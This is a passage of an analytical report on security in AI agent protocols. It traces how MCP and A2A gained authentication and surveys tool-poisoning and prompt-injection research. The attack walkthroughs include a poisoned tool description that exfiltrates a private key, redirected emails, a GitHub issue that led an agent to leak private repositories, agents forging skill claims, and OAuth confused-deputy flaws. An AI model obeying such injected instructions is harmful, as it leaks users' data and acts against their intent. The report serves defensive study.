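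Download counts can overstate or understate MCP's use. Automated builds inflate them, as does other software that includes the SDK as a dependency, even if nobody uses that part of it. But only the operator of a remote server has to install its code, however many people use the server. Anthropic's directory lists more than 950 servers, and the company says millions of people use them every day through Claude. Those people don't need to download an SDK. Downloads are therefore better evidence of developer activity than of the number of users.

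### From reading data to changing it

The best evidence of what agents do with MCP comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 from public servers on GitHub and Smithery, a catalogue of MCP servers. Stein sorted them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Over the 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use. Most of the increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

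These percentages are estimates of use, and Acharya and Gupta wrongly report them as shares of all tools. Stein estimated use from npm and PyPI downloads, which were available for 3,854 servers with 42,498 tools, about a quarter of the total. Downloads don't show whether an agent ever called a tool. Someone who installs a server for its search function also receives any tools it has for deleting files. The data also exclude companies' internal servers, which Latent Space describes as a large and mostly invisible part of MCP's adoption. The shift towards action is large enough that it is probably real, but 65% is only a rough estimate.

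Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools supported medium-stakes tasks, such as editing files, but Stein found rapid growth in tools for financial transactions. One server, from Coinbase, lets an agent send cryptocurrency. An attacker who reaches such an agent can cause a loss that is hard to reverse, whereas an agent that can only read data has fewer ways to do harm. The damage that a missing login or an injected instruction could do therefore grew after MCP's designers had made their first security decisions.

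Servers also became easier to build than the designers could have expected. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Repairs are harder to coordinate as a result, because each owner has to add a login separately, and some may not know much about the code they run.

### Months instead of decades

MCP went through the early stages of email's history far more quickly.

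| Stage | Email | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| First specification | 1981, revised in 1982 | November 2024 |
| Wide use | From the 1990s, as the internet opened to the public | From 2025 |
| First rules for authentication | 2006, with the experimental version of SPF | March 2025, as an optional part of the specification |
| Time from specification to rules | About 24 years, counting from 1982 | Four months |

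SPF is only a rough comparison for MCP's authorization rules, because SPF checks which domain sent a message, while MCP's rules check who is calling a server. The timing also differs. Email was in wide use for at least a decade before SPF appeared. The MCP revision that added the first authorization rules came out on March 26, 2025, four months after the protocol's launch and at about the time OpenAI and Google announced their support. Most of the growth in downloads came later, so VentureBeat is wrong that the rules "arrived six months after widespread deployment".

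But according to Latent Space, the March rules weren't ready for large companies, and a revision in June had to fix them. The rules also didn't help servers on the 2024 version until their owners updated them.

Still, MCP's old servers are probably a smaller obstacle than email's were. SDK downloads roughly quadrupled in the first seven months of 2026, so developers probably wrote most of the servers now in use after MCP had its first authorization rules. If a recent remote server has no login, its developer probably didn't think it needed one or didn't bother to add it. Merritt Baer, chief security officer at the AI security company Enkrypt AI, told VentureBeat that MCP was repeating "the same mistake we've seen in every major protocol rollout: insecure defaults". Her criticism applies even to servers written in 2026, because authorization is still optional.

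## Tool descriptions and results that models obey, 2025–2026

A login lets an MCP server identify its callers, but it doesn't control what text the server sends to the model. During 2025, security researchers repeatedly got models to follow instructions hidden in tool descriptions and in the data that tools returned. Their experiments are the best evidence on whether agent protocols trust inputs by default.

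### How one server's text affects another's tools

Tool descriptions reach the model before the user's first request and usually stay in its context for the whole conversation, so a description can influence the model even if the tool never runs. Results and error messages arrive after each call, just before the model's next decision, and models often try to fix reported errors. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather tool that returns an error message containing a request to verify the user's identity with a different tool.

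Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *When MCP Servers Attack* that the model chooses tools by their descriptions, not their behavior. A host could check those descriptions against a local server's code, but it cannot inspect a remote server's code.

A single model writes the calls to every server, with all the servers' descriptions in its context. A sentence in a ticket server's description can therefore change the recipient of an email sent through another server, even though the two servers never communicate directly. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) say in *Systematization of Knowledge* that in many MCP implementations context, metadata and instructions "coexist without strong isolation".

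### Poisoned descriptions and changed definitions

Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's description. The term comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the Zurich security company Invariant Labs published on April 1, 2025. The company's researchers built a server with a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also told the model to read a settings file and a private login key from the user's computer and pass their contents to the tool as an extra argument. When a user of the code editor Cursor asked for a sum, the agent followed these instructions. Cursor asked for permission before the call, but its dialog didn't show the full arguments, so the user could approve the call without seeing the key.

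In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted mail server and to their own malicious one. The malicious server again offered only an adding tool, but in the tool's description they claimed that all emails had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. The agent sent the user's emails to that address, even when the user had named a different recipient. It did not have to call the malicious tool for this to happen, and the changed address was visible only in the arguments of the mail call.

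Invariant Labs says MCP's security model assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy. That fairly describes how hosts behaved, but the specification tells developers to treat tools as arbitrary code.

As with browser extensions, approving a tool once isn't enough, because its server can change the description afterwards. Security researchers call this a rug pull. A local server can also change without the user noticing. Zhao and colleagues explain that the installation settings its developer supplies can make the host fetch the newest version at every launch.

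Invariant Labs recommends that clients store a fingerprint of each tool's description and check it before using the tool. This would catch a changed description, but not a remote server that keeps its description and starts returning different results. A pinned npm package is safer in this respect because its code stays the same.

Researchers have tested changed tool definitions less than other attacks. Acharya and Gupta compared three MCP benchmarks and concluded that none addressed the problem. *MCPShield* (2026) evaluates a defence against 76 malicious servers, 16 of which use this attack.

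### The GitHub case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 26, 2025) showed that an attacker doesn't need to run a server. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent work with a user's repositories, the folders that hold a project's code. Anyone with a GitHub account can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers set up an account with one public repository and several private ones. On the public one, they posted an issue containing instructions for an AI agent.

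The account's owner then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude Opus 4, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, followed its instructions to collect information from the private repositories, and put what it found in a proposed change to the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. The account was a demonstration, so no real user lost anything.

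GitHub's server had no bug. *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, from heise online, explains that the agent could see the private repositories because it worked through the user's own account. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing its server.

Willison (2025) described the case as combining access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. The ChatGPT plugin attack of 2023 needed two plugins to meet these three conditions, but GitHub's server met them all by itself, so a user who connected only that trusted server was still exposed.

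### What controlled studies measured

Demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often it does. The largest test of tool poisoning is *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote poisoned tool descriptions to accompany 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. They report 1,348 test cases, although their counts for the three types of attack add up to 1,497. In each case, they gave a model the server's real tools, one poisoned tool and an ordinary request, and recorded which calls the model produced. An attack succeeded if the model used a real tool to carry out the instructions in the poisoned description.

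Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini, and the lowest was 5.1%, for a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with reasoning turned off. Attacks that altered a detail of an action the user had requested, such as an email's recipient, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. The researchers suggest these changes are harder to notice because the action still matches the request.

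Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models were often more vulnerable, which they attribute to those models' skill at following instructions. Their evidence that reasoning increases vulnerability is stronger than their evidence that size does. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate for every Qwen3 model they tested, in one case from 23.7% to 58.5%. But with reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the largest model less vulnerable than the 32-billion one. Some weaker models may also have seemed less vulnerable because they couldn't carry out the attack, not because they resisted it.

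Zhao and colleagues tested complete applications instead of models alone. They ran each attack 15 times on each of ten host–model pairs, drawn from three hosts and five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their poisoned tool description succeeded in 89.3% of runs, and their malicious tool result succeeded in all of them. The researchers built only one malicious server for each category of attack, so the repeated runs show how reliably one example works, not how well others would. They also say that in the tool-result attack, models passed malicious content on to the user, which is less serious than acting on it themselves.

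Guo and colleagues ran each of their attacks ten times. Redirecting another server's tool and changing a tool's definition after approval each worked eight times, and putting instructions in a tool's results worked nine times. With so few runs, eight successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%.

These studies count success differently, so their rates can't be ranked. The first two tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their figures may not apply to models in use by late 2026. They are better evidence that the weakness was common across different companies' models than of how common it remains.

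### The 78.3% figure and the number of servers

According to a widely quoted result, attacks on an agent with five MCP servers succeed 78.3% of the time. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, attributes the figure to Unit 42 but links to a blog post by a different security company. The figure also appears in *Breaking the Protocol* (2026), which is probably its source. In the experiment reported there, an attacker already controlled one of the five servers. When that server was the only one connected, the success rate was 47.8%. The experiment therefore suggests that attacks from a hostile server succeed more often when other servers are also connected, but it doesn't show that an ordinary agent with five servers has a 78.3% chance of being successfully attacked.

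That chance also depends on how likely the agent is to connect to a hostile server. If a share p of all servers is hostile and a user picks n servers independently, the chance of picking at least one hostile server is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 2%, a figure assumed only for illustration, the chance would be 9.6% for five servers and 33.2% for twenty.

| Servers connected | If 2% are hostile | If 5.5% are hostile |
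|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 24.6% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 43.2% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 67.7% |

If an attacker who controls one of an agent's five servers succeeds 78.3% of the time, the overall chance that an agent with five servers connects to a hostile one and falls for its attack is about 7.5%.

The higher share in the table comes from a Queen's University study that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers, according to VentureBeat. Some of the tool descriptions it counted may be merely promotional, like the one with instructions for ChatGPT to always use Expedia for travel questions, so 5.5% probably overstates the share of hostile servers.

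The calculation also assumes that users choose servers at random. The risk is lower than the table shows for someone who installs only servers from well-known companies, and it may be higher for someone who installs whatever a search turns up. A larger omission is that a hostile message can reach an agent through a legitimate server, as in the GitHub case. Exposure therefore also depends on how much text from strangers the agent reads.

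### Why authentication does not stop injection

SMTP servers accepted false claims about who had sent a message, but prompt injection can work even when every claim about the sender is true. The attacker in the GitHub case needed only an ordinary account to post the issue, which appeared under that account's name. The MCP server was GitHub's own, and the user had authorized the agent's access. Stronger authentication at any of these points would not have prevented the attack, because the identities and permissions were already genuine.

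Email authentication has a similar limit, since a scammer with a lookalike domain can pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC. But the scammer still has to persuade the recipient. An agent that obeys an injected instruction can read private files and send them out before anyone sees the message.

Authentication prevents some related attacks. Zhao and colleagues describe a malicious server that is labeled as the official PayPal server so that the model will choose it over the real one. A host that verified who operates each server could expose the impostor. Authentication can also limit who can supply text. An agent that reads only messages from a company's own staff has fewer possible attackers than one that reads public issues, though a thief with an employee's password would still get through. Even a genuine A2A Agent Card can contain text meant to steer the agent that reads it.

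On this evidence, agent protocols largely do trust inputs by default when passing them to the model. The GitHub attack worked without a faulty implementation, and the hosts that Zhao and colleagues tested did not filter tool results before adding them to the context. The claim is less accurate for what the model does next, because Claude Desktop asked users by default to confirm individual tool calls. Outside text could therefore steer the agent only if the user approved the calls or had turned off the confirmation prompts.

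### How far training and user approval help

The studies suggest that training models to distrust instructions from outside sources sometimes works. When Zhao and colleagues offered models a malicious data source with an attractive description, GPT-4o chose it every time. OpenAI's o3 chose it in 13.3% of runs and usually used no source at all, because it doubted that the source was authentic. But o3 followed the poisoned tool description in every run. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, no model explicitly refused more than 3% of the attacks. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the instruction. Claude Opus 4, the model in the GitHub case, was one of the most carefully trained of its time.

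Developers can also add warnings to the system prompt, the standing instructions a host gives its model. Zhao and colleagues found that one poisoned description always worked on GPT-4o in a simple host. When they replaced that host's system prompt with Cursor's, the success rate fell to 6.7%. But the same description succeeded in at least 93% of runs with every other model they tried in Cursor. *Breaking the Protocol* reports a smaller improvement. An instruction never to pass data between servers without the user's consent cut the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 47.2%. A system prompt is easy to change and worth improving, but an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one works.

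Scanners that look for suspicious text are another partial defence. Invariant Labs released a free one ten days after describing tool poisoning (*Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025). Zhao and colleagues ran it on 120 malicious servers they had generated, and it flagged four. The test was somewhat unfair, because the scanner concentrates on tool descriptions and only ten of the servers were built around poisoned descriptions. A Tencent scanner that uses a language model to read the server's code did better overall, but it also caught only four of those ten, and each scan took about ten minutes.

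MCP's rules rely most on user approval as a defence, and Gaire and colleagues say it is often the only one. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers can avoid the GitHub attack by checking each action before they approve it, but the researchers suspected that many choose "always allow" instead. This is understandable, since an agent that makes dozens of calls to finish a task would otherwise interrupt its user each time.

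A careful user also needs to see what the agent is about to do. In the redirected email experiment, the user would have had a good chance of noticing the attack if a dialog had shown the recipient's address. Cursor's dialog hid such details. Each host can easily fix this by showing the tool call's full arguments, which doesn't require changing MCP. Separating trusted from untrusted content requires more extensive changes to the agent.

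A host's developers must also decide which actions need the user's confirmation. Guo and colleagues found that agents could read and create files without confirmation, but needed it to delete files or run code. These defaults protect files from damage better than they protect secrets from theft, because a thief only needs the agent to read a password and pass it on.

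## A2A and the problem of agents that describe themselves, 2025–2026

MCP's designers began with programs on one person's computer, while Google designed Agent2Agent (A2A) for agents that belong to different companies. Google therefore had more reason to address authentication early, and A2A supported standard web authentication from its first version. This makes it a partial counterexample to the claim that agent protocols deferred authentication. But authentication doesn't show whether an agent can do what it advertises, and A2A clients choose agents largely by descriptions that the agents' owners write.

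### Logins from the first version

Google announced A2A on April 9, 2025, two weeks after MCP's first authorization rules came out. Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues (2025) listed "secure by default" among the protocol's five design principles in *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*. They promised that A2A would support the same login methods as OpenAPI, a standard format for describing web services. These methods include OAuth and API keys. More than 50 companies backed the draft. Google handed the project to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and the specification had reached version 1.0.1 by May 2026.

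A developer who leaves out the login fields can still publish a valid A2A description of an agent that accepts any caller, so "secure by default" overstates what A2A does. In this respect A2A is no stricter than MCP. But A2A always gave developers a standard way to announce that an agent requires a login, which MCP at first did not.

### From card to result

In Google's example, a hiring manager asks an agent to find software engineers, and another agent later helps with background checks. To delegate that check, the manager's agent first needs the other agent's card. The card's owner can publish it at a fixed address on a website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. A client can also get cards from a registry or from its administrator. Part of a card for an imaginary agent might look like this:

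```json
{
  "name": "Clear Check",
  "description": "Background checks for employers",
  "skills": [{
    "id": "employment-history",
    "name": "Employment history",
    "description": "Confirms past jobs with former employers",
    "tags": ["hiring", "screening"]
  }]
}
```

Clear Check's owner wrote all the text in its agent card. A card has 14 possible fields, eight of them compulsory, according to *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026). The compulsory fields include the name, description and skills, while the login requirements and signatures are optional. The client puts the card's text into its model's context, so a card can carry injected instructions just as a poisoned tool description can.

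Next, the client logs in using a method listed on the card. The credentials travel with the web request, outside the A2A message, and identify only the agent at the other end of that connection. The client then sends its request, and Clear Check either answers at once or opens a task. While the task runs, Clear Check can send progress updates or pause to ask for more information or further authorization.

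The task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. If it succeeds, the client receives a report, which A2A calls an artifact. The client can't see whether Clear Check contacted any former employers or made up the report.

### Eleven weaknesses in the specification

Lotfi and colleagues examined version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification rather than any particular product. They used language models to break the text into 929 statements and checked these against the original. Of these, 283 described how an exchange moves from one state to another, such as from working to completed. They combined those 283 into a model with 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched it for sequences of permitted steps that would defeat one of the specification's security goals.

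Five searches produced 17 candidate weaknesses. An automated check rejected one, and three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate, and rejected four that existing rules already prevented. Excluding the duplicate, the method's precision was 11 out of 15, or 73.3%. This figure measures the automated search. All 11 published weaknesses passed human review, although the reviewers had helped build the method.

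The researchers also report an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of real weaknesses that a method finds. The score implies a recall of 100%, but they could calculate recall only over their own candidate weaknesses, so the result doesn't rule out other weaknesses in A2A.

All 11 weaknesses remain even with every optional safeguard turned on.

| Stage | Weaknesses |
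|---|---|
| Discovery | An agent can claim skills it lacks. The rules for trusting signing keys have a gap. |
| Starting a task | One client can enter another client's conversation. |
| Carrying out a task | Updates can continue after a client loses access. Results sent in pieces lack an integrity check. A task can change between a permission check and its use. Notifications can go to an unverified address. |
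| Pausing a task | An agent can gain broader permissions than it should. The user's identity gets lost along a chain of agents. Agents can wait for each other in a circle. A paused task has no time limit. |

None of the 11 weaknesses belongs to the authentication stage, where A2A relies on established web standards. This supports the view that A2A's designers handled ordinary logins fairly well. The weaknesses range in seriousness from a task that waits forever, which is a nuisance, to a stranger in a private conversation, who could cause real harm.

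#### Conversations without an owner

A2A groups related tasks into a context, which lets an agent refer to earlier parts of a conversation. The specification ties each task to the client that created it, but has no such rule for contexts. A client with a valid login can therefore start a new task using another client's context identifier. The server then uses the other client's history to answer, and that history might include business data or earlier approvals. The intruder's messages are also added to the history and can distort the other client's later results.

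The intruder needs to know the identifier. A long random one would be hard to guess, but servers may also accept identifiers that clients choose, and a client might choose a predictable one, such as a customer number. Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server record who created each context and refuse access to anyone the owner has not shared it with. A server's operator could probably do this without waiting for anyone else, and its own clients would benefit immediately.

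#### Identity lost between agents

Suppose Clear Check passes part of its work to a third agent that handles university records. That agent requests authorization to open the candidate's file. The request travels back through Clear Check to the manager's agent, which shows it to her. Nothing in the request identifies the records agent, so it appears to come from the manager's own agent. If she supplies a credential that passes through Clear Check, a dishonest Clear Check can copy and reuse it.

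SPF has a similar problem with forwarded email. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed record of the original user and every agent in the chain, and credentials that only the intended agent can use. OAuth already has extensions for both. But the record is useful only if each agent passes it on, so this fix requires much more cooperation than giving contexts an owner.

An official A2A extension called Traceability adds identifiers for following a request through several agents. Kang and Diponegoro (2026) point out in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* that it doesn't provide tamper-evident logs, so it can't replace a signed record.

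#### Skills that nobody has checked

A dishonest agent could advertise background checks, copy the candidate's details and return an invented report without breaking any of A2A's rules. Signing the card wouldn't prevent this, because the signature would correctly identify the dishonest publisher.

It is debatable whether this is a flaw in A2A. HTTPS doesn't show that an online shop will deliver its goods either, and shoppers rely on reputation and the law for that. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that A2A leaves the legal relationship between organizations outside the protocol. But an agent can choose a supplier within seconds from the supplier's description of itself, even if no person involved has heard of the company, so a false description is more dangerous to an agent's user than to a careful shopper.

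#### The maintainers' response

Lotfi and colleagues reported the context and identity weaknesses, which they considered the most severe, to A2A's maintainers and proposed fixes. They say the project's steering committee has responded and is working with them, but report no change to the specification. They do not establish whether the fixes would be compatible with A2A's official software libraries.

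### When a false claim causes harm

Lotfi and colleagues checked the three attacks described above in formal models, not on running agents. In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested working agents on 975 pairs of business tasks over A2A and two other protocols. The tasks in each pair were identical except that in one, a participant with a valid login misused something it was entitled to send, for example by overstating its abilities or claiming an approval it had no authority to give.

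The immediate attack's success rate was often 90% or higher. But these successes led to harm between 7.1% and 100% of the time, because later agents could still catch the problem. In one example, a misleading description causes a coordinating agent to choose the wrong payment service. The next agent might accept that service's answer and mark a batch of payments as ready, or check the evidence and hold the batch.

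The researchers also tested a guard that checks whether the sender of a message has authority over its proposed use. In finance tasks, the guard reduced the immediate success rate of attacks from 86.1% to 53.8% and their rate of conversion into harm from 65.5% to 31.2%. The agents also completed fewer tasks.

### 310 public cards

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues requested an Agent Card from each of 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Two people labelled each card from its text alone. They disagreed at first about ten cards, and after discussing those, they classed 282 of the 310 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious.

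The malicious card, from emc2ai.io, advertised an agent called Einstein. Its description said that when recommending cryptocurrency agents or blockchain tools, "Einstein should be the top recommendation". This resembles the Expedia plugin's instruction to ChatGPT. "Malicious" may be too strong, since the researchers didn't test what the agent did once a client had chosen it. The card shows at least one owner tried to influence the models that choose agents, but it is weak evidence of serious attacks.

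The paper doesn't report how many cards were signed or required a login, so its survey can't show how often A2A developers use the optional protections. That figure would be the best test of whether the protocol trusts callers by default in practice.

#### What the survey missed

The small number of cards contrasts with the more than 150 organizations that backed A2A by April 2026, according to a Linux Foundation figure cited in Identra's *What is the A2A protocol?*. Both numbers can be right, because endorsing a standard takes much less effort than running a public agent. Public use of A2A also looks small compared with the thousands of live remote MCP servers that other researchers found using a different search method.

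The survey would have missed most private use. Companies can give a card directly to the clients that need it or keep it in an internal registry. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs a registry that holds Agent Cards, according to Kang and Diponegoro. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a trimmed version of the card that has no fields for signatures or login requirements. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that A2A's guidance also recommends protecting cards that reveal sensitive capabilities. The most careful operators are therefore the least likely to appear in a public survey.

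The search probably also missed cards on subdomains, such as `agents.example.com`. It excluded cards missing any of the eight fields that version 1.0 requires, which may have removed agents built for earlier versions.

If most A2A use is private, false cards are a smaller problem for now, because an administrator usually decides which agents may connect. The protocol would also be easier to change, since a new requirement would break only a few hundred public agents, though the number of private agents it would break is unknown.

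#### Screening cards with a model

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also tested whether a language model could screen cards before a client used them. When they planted attacks in real cards, the best model, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged one of 60 harmless cards. On the 310 unmodified cards, it caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones but also flagged 14 harmless ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged almost half of the harmless cards.

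Screening could help decide which cards a person should review. It is less suited to rejecting cards automatically because, as with npm packages, even a low error rate would block many honest publishers. The researchers also left the study of attackers who adapt their cards over time to future work.

### How ANP and Agora handle identity

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) makes identity its first layer. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues explain in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) that it uses decentralized identifiers, a W3C standard that lets an agent prove its identity with a cryptographic key, without a central authority. Agents can then encrypt their messages, agree on how to communicate, and read descriptions of each other's abilities.

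Agora, another protocol, lets agents negotiate how they will communicate by exchanging Protocol Documents, which describe a method that a language model can read and adopt. Agents that have never met can reuse the same document. Anbiaee and colleagues say that Agora's design assumes cooperative participants and doesn't define a threat model, a description of the attacks it should withstand. This is a very clear example of trust by default, and a hostile agent could presumably exploit it by hiding instructions in a Protocol Document.

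ANP's stronger identities make impersonation harder but don't make an agent honest. Liu and colleagues tested ANP along with other protocols, and the attackers in their tests used valid credentials throughout.

### What a signature proves

A2A introduced signatures for agent cards in version 0.3, and version 1.0 set exact rules for them, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The signer converts the card to a standard form, so that the same contents always produce the same bytes, and signs those bytes with a private key. The client repeats the conversion and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one letter of the card.

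A valid signature shows that the key's holder signed this exact card. HTTPS already shows which domain a card came from, so a signature adds most when the client gets the card from a registry or a stored copy. The client still has to decide whose keys to trust. It can't safely rely on a key address in the card, because an impostor could supply the address of their own key.

Signing is optional, and the specification recommends that clients verify signatures when cards have them, which *Law at the Speed of AI* calls "a baseline rather than a guarantee". Someone who can alter a card in a registry can also delete its signature, and a client that accepts unsigned cards would not detect the change. To prevent this, the client must be set up in advance to require a signature on that card. Even then, the signature confirms only the publisher's identity, as with ActiveX controls.

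Some proposals would make more of an agent's description verifiable. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *InterSAGE* that a web certificate ties a key to a domain name but does not show who built an agent or what code it runs. They propose an identity card with separate signatures for the developer, the code, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs, so that an attacker who took over the operator's systems could not pass off different code as the developer's. Skill distributors and tool providers would sign the claims about an agent's skills and tools. This would show where a skill came from, but not whether the agent uses it honestly. Zou and colleagues present only a design and leave performance tests for later papers.

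*Cartograph* (2026) proposes that a directory's operator, not the publisher, write and sign each tool server's description. The operator may use the publisher's text as a hint but never copies it word for word. A similar system for A2A would probably have removed Einstein's recommendation of itself, unless the instruction also influenced whatever wrote the new description. Clients would have to trust the directory's operator instead of each publisher.

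Another draft, submitted to the IETF, includes a way to exchange tokens when one agent delegates work to another, which might help preserve the user's identity. ERC-8004, also a draft, would use the Ethereum blockchain to record feedback on agents and the results of independent checks, according to Kang and Diponegoro. Feedback could reveal an agent that performs badly, but a dishonest owner might create extra accounts to praise their own agent.

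Lotfi and colleagues propose that an independent party sign a time-limited statement that an agent has a particular skill. Clients would check it before delegating a sensitive task. Someone would have to pay for the testing, and the agent's owner could change the model behind it the next day. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that such a statement wouldn't cover how the agent behaves when it runs. The independent party could also be deceived, as VeriSign was over the Microsoft certificates.

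## Adding authorization to MCP, March 2025–September 2026

A2A let agents announce a standard login method from its first version. MCP gained its first login rules four months after launch, and its designers revised them three times over the next 16 months. These revisions help test the claim that the designers deferred authentication. Each revision addressed weaknesses that attackers could have exploited before then, and OAuth already had remedies for some of those weaknesses.

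### From refusal to tool call

OAuth divides the work among three programs. The client is the application that wants access, the MCP server protects the tools, and the authorization server, or login service, checks the user's identity and issues tokens. Suppose a chat app wants to file a ticket through a remote MCP server that requires a login. Under the July 2026 rules on the Model Context Protocol authorization page, the exchange has seven steps:

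1. The app sends a request without a token. The ticket server refuses it with error 401 and gives the address of a short document about itself.
2. The app fetches that document, which names the login service. It then fetches a second document from the login service, with the addresses for logging in and collecting tokens.
3. The app identifies itself to the login service with a client ID. It may already have one, register for one on the spot, or use a web address that describes it.
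4. The app opens the login service's page in the user's browser. The user logs in there and approves the access, so the app never sees the password.
5. The login service sends the browser back to the app with a one-time code.
6. The app sends the code directly to the login service and receives an access token. It may also receive a refresh token, which lets it obtain new access tokens without asking the user again.
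7. The app repeats its original request with the access token attached. The ticket server checks the token and files the ticket.

The app can start with few permissions and ask for more later. When the server refuses a call because the token doesn't cover it, it can name the missing permission, and the app can then ask the user to approve it. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, expects agents to need extra permissions more often than ordinary applications, because agents' tasks run longer and change along the way.

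### How PKCE protects the one-time code

The one-time code passes through the user's browser, where another program might intercept it. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes the code useless without a secret that an interceptor wouldn't have. Before opening the browser, the app generates this secret, a long random value, and computes a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly unscramble. It sends only the scrambled version with the login request. When the app redeems the code, it sends the secret, and the login service scrambles it and checks that the result matches the earlier version.

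Model Context Protocol (2026) requires clients to use PKCE and to confirm that the login service supports it. The login service also has to perform the PKCE check correctly. Wiz's *CVE-2025-4144* describes a flaw that let an attacker make workers-oauth-provider, a login library for MCP, skip the check. Researchers found the flaw in April 2025. PKCE also relies on the app sending its secret to the right login service, and some of the attacks that later revisions address cause the app to send it to the wrong one.

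### March and June 2025: a login, then tokens for one server

The March 26, 2025 revision of MCP gave developers a standard login method based on a draft of OAuth 2.1, which includes PKCE. Clients looked for the login service at the MCP server's own address, so developers had to build one or put the MCP server in front of an existing one. This was awkward for companies whose employees already logged in through a central system. The designers began to replace these rules almost at once, and by April 11 the identity company Descope (2025) was writing about the draft that became the June revision.

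The June 18, 2025 revision separated the MCP server from the login service. The server now only has to check tokens and direct clients to the login service, which another organization can run.

The June revision also restricted where a token works. Suppose a company's mail server and ticket server both accept any valid token from the same login service. A dishonest operator of the ticket server could copy the token from a user's request and use it to read her mail. To prevent this, the client must use a `resource` parameter to name the server the token is for, both when it opens the login page and when it redeems the code for a token. The login service writes that name into the token, and an MCP server must reject any token issued for a different server.

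MCP servers must not forward a client's token to another service. According to the security guidance on the official MCP site, forwarding can let a client bypass limits the MCP server enforces, and the other service's logs may misidentify who sent a request.

Binding a token to one server requires action by the client, the login service and the MCP server. Clients must send the `resource` parameter even to login services that don't support it, and those may issue tokens that name no server. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software and so has an interest in the matter, says developers still widely omit both the parameter and the server's check that a token was issued for it. On October 20, 2026, 16 months after the June revision, the maintainers of MCP's official TypeScript SDK disclosed that servers built with it accepted tokens for other services. According to KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026),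 fixing this requires developers to change a setting as well as install the update.

### The confused deputy

Some MCP servers stand between chat apps and an online service that has its own login, which can make them confused deputies.

Suppose a company runs an MCP server that gives chat apps access to an online calendar. The calendar's login service doesn't register new clients automatically, so the MCP server uses one fixed client ID there for every chat app. When an employee connects her chat app and approves the access, the login service stores a cookie in her browser so it can skip the approval step for that client ID next time.

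An attacker registers a new client with the MCP server and lists their own website as the address to receive the one-time code. They send the employee a link that starts a login for this client. When she clicks it, her browser sends the cookie. The calendar's login service recognizes the client ID she approved earlier and skips the consent screen. The MCP server then sends a code to the attacker's website, and the attacker exchanges it for a token and reads her calendar.

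PKCE doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker started the login and knows the secret. Binding the token to one server doesn't help, since the attacker wants to use it at that server. As in cross-site request forgery, the cookie doesn't show that the user wanted the request.

To prevent this, the MCP server must ask for consent itself, separately for each client, before it sends the user to the calendar's login service. Its consent page must name the client, the permissions it wants and the address that will receive the code. Model Context Protocol (2025), the June 2025 version of the security guidance, also requires the server to check that this address exactly matches the registered one. Each developer still has a good deal to get right. For example, if the server sets its own consent cookie before the user approves, the consent page is useless.

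Researchers have found this weakness in real software. CIRCL's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025) reproduces an October 2025 advisory about FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers. The problem arose when developers used FastMCP with login services that don't support automatic registration, such as Microsoft's Entra ID. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes one-click account takeover flaws at well-known organizations and traces them to a shared client ID.

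### November 2025: identity documents in place of open registration

In the calendar attack, the attacker could register a client without proving anything. MCP's designers had recommended this open registration, called Dynamic Client Registration, because they wanted any client to work with any server. A program sends a login service its name and the address where it wants to receive codes, and gets a client ID in return. Nobody has to verify the name, so an attacker can register under the name of a popular chat app. *Two Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s MCP SDK Enable OAuth Token Theft* (Waizel, Aviv and colleagues, 2025) reports that version 1.10.1 of the SDK let any client register with any return address.

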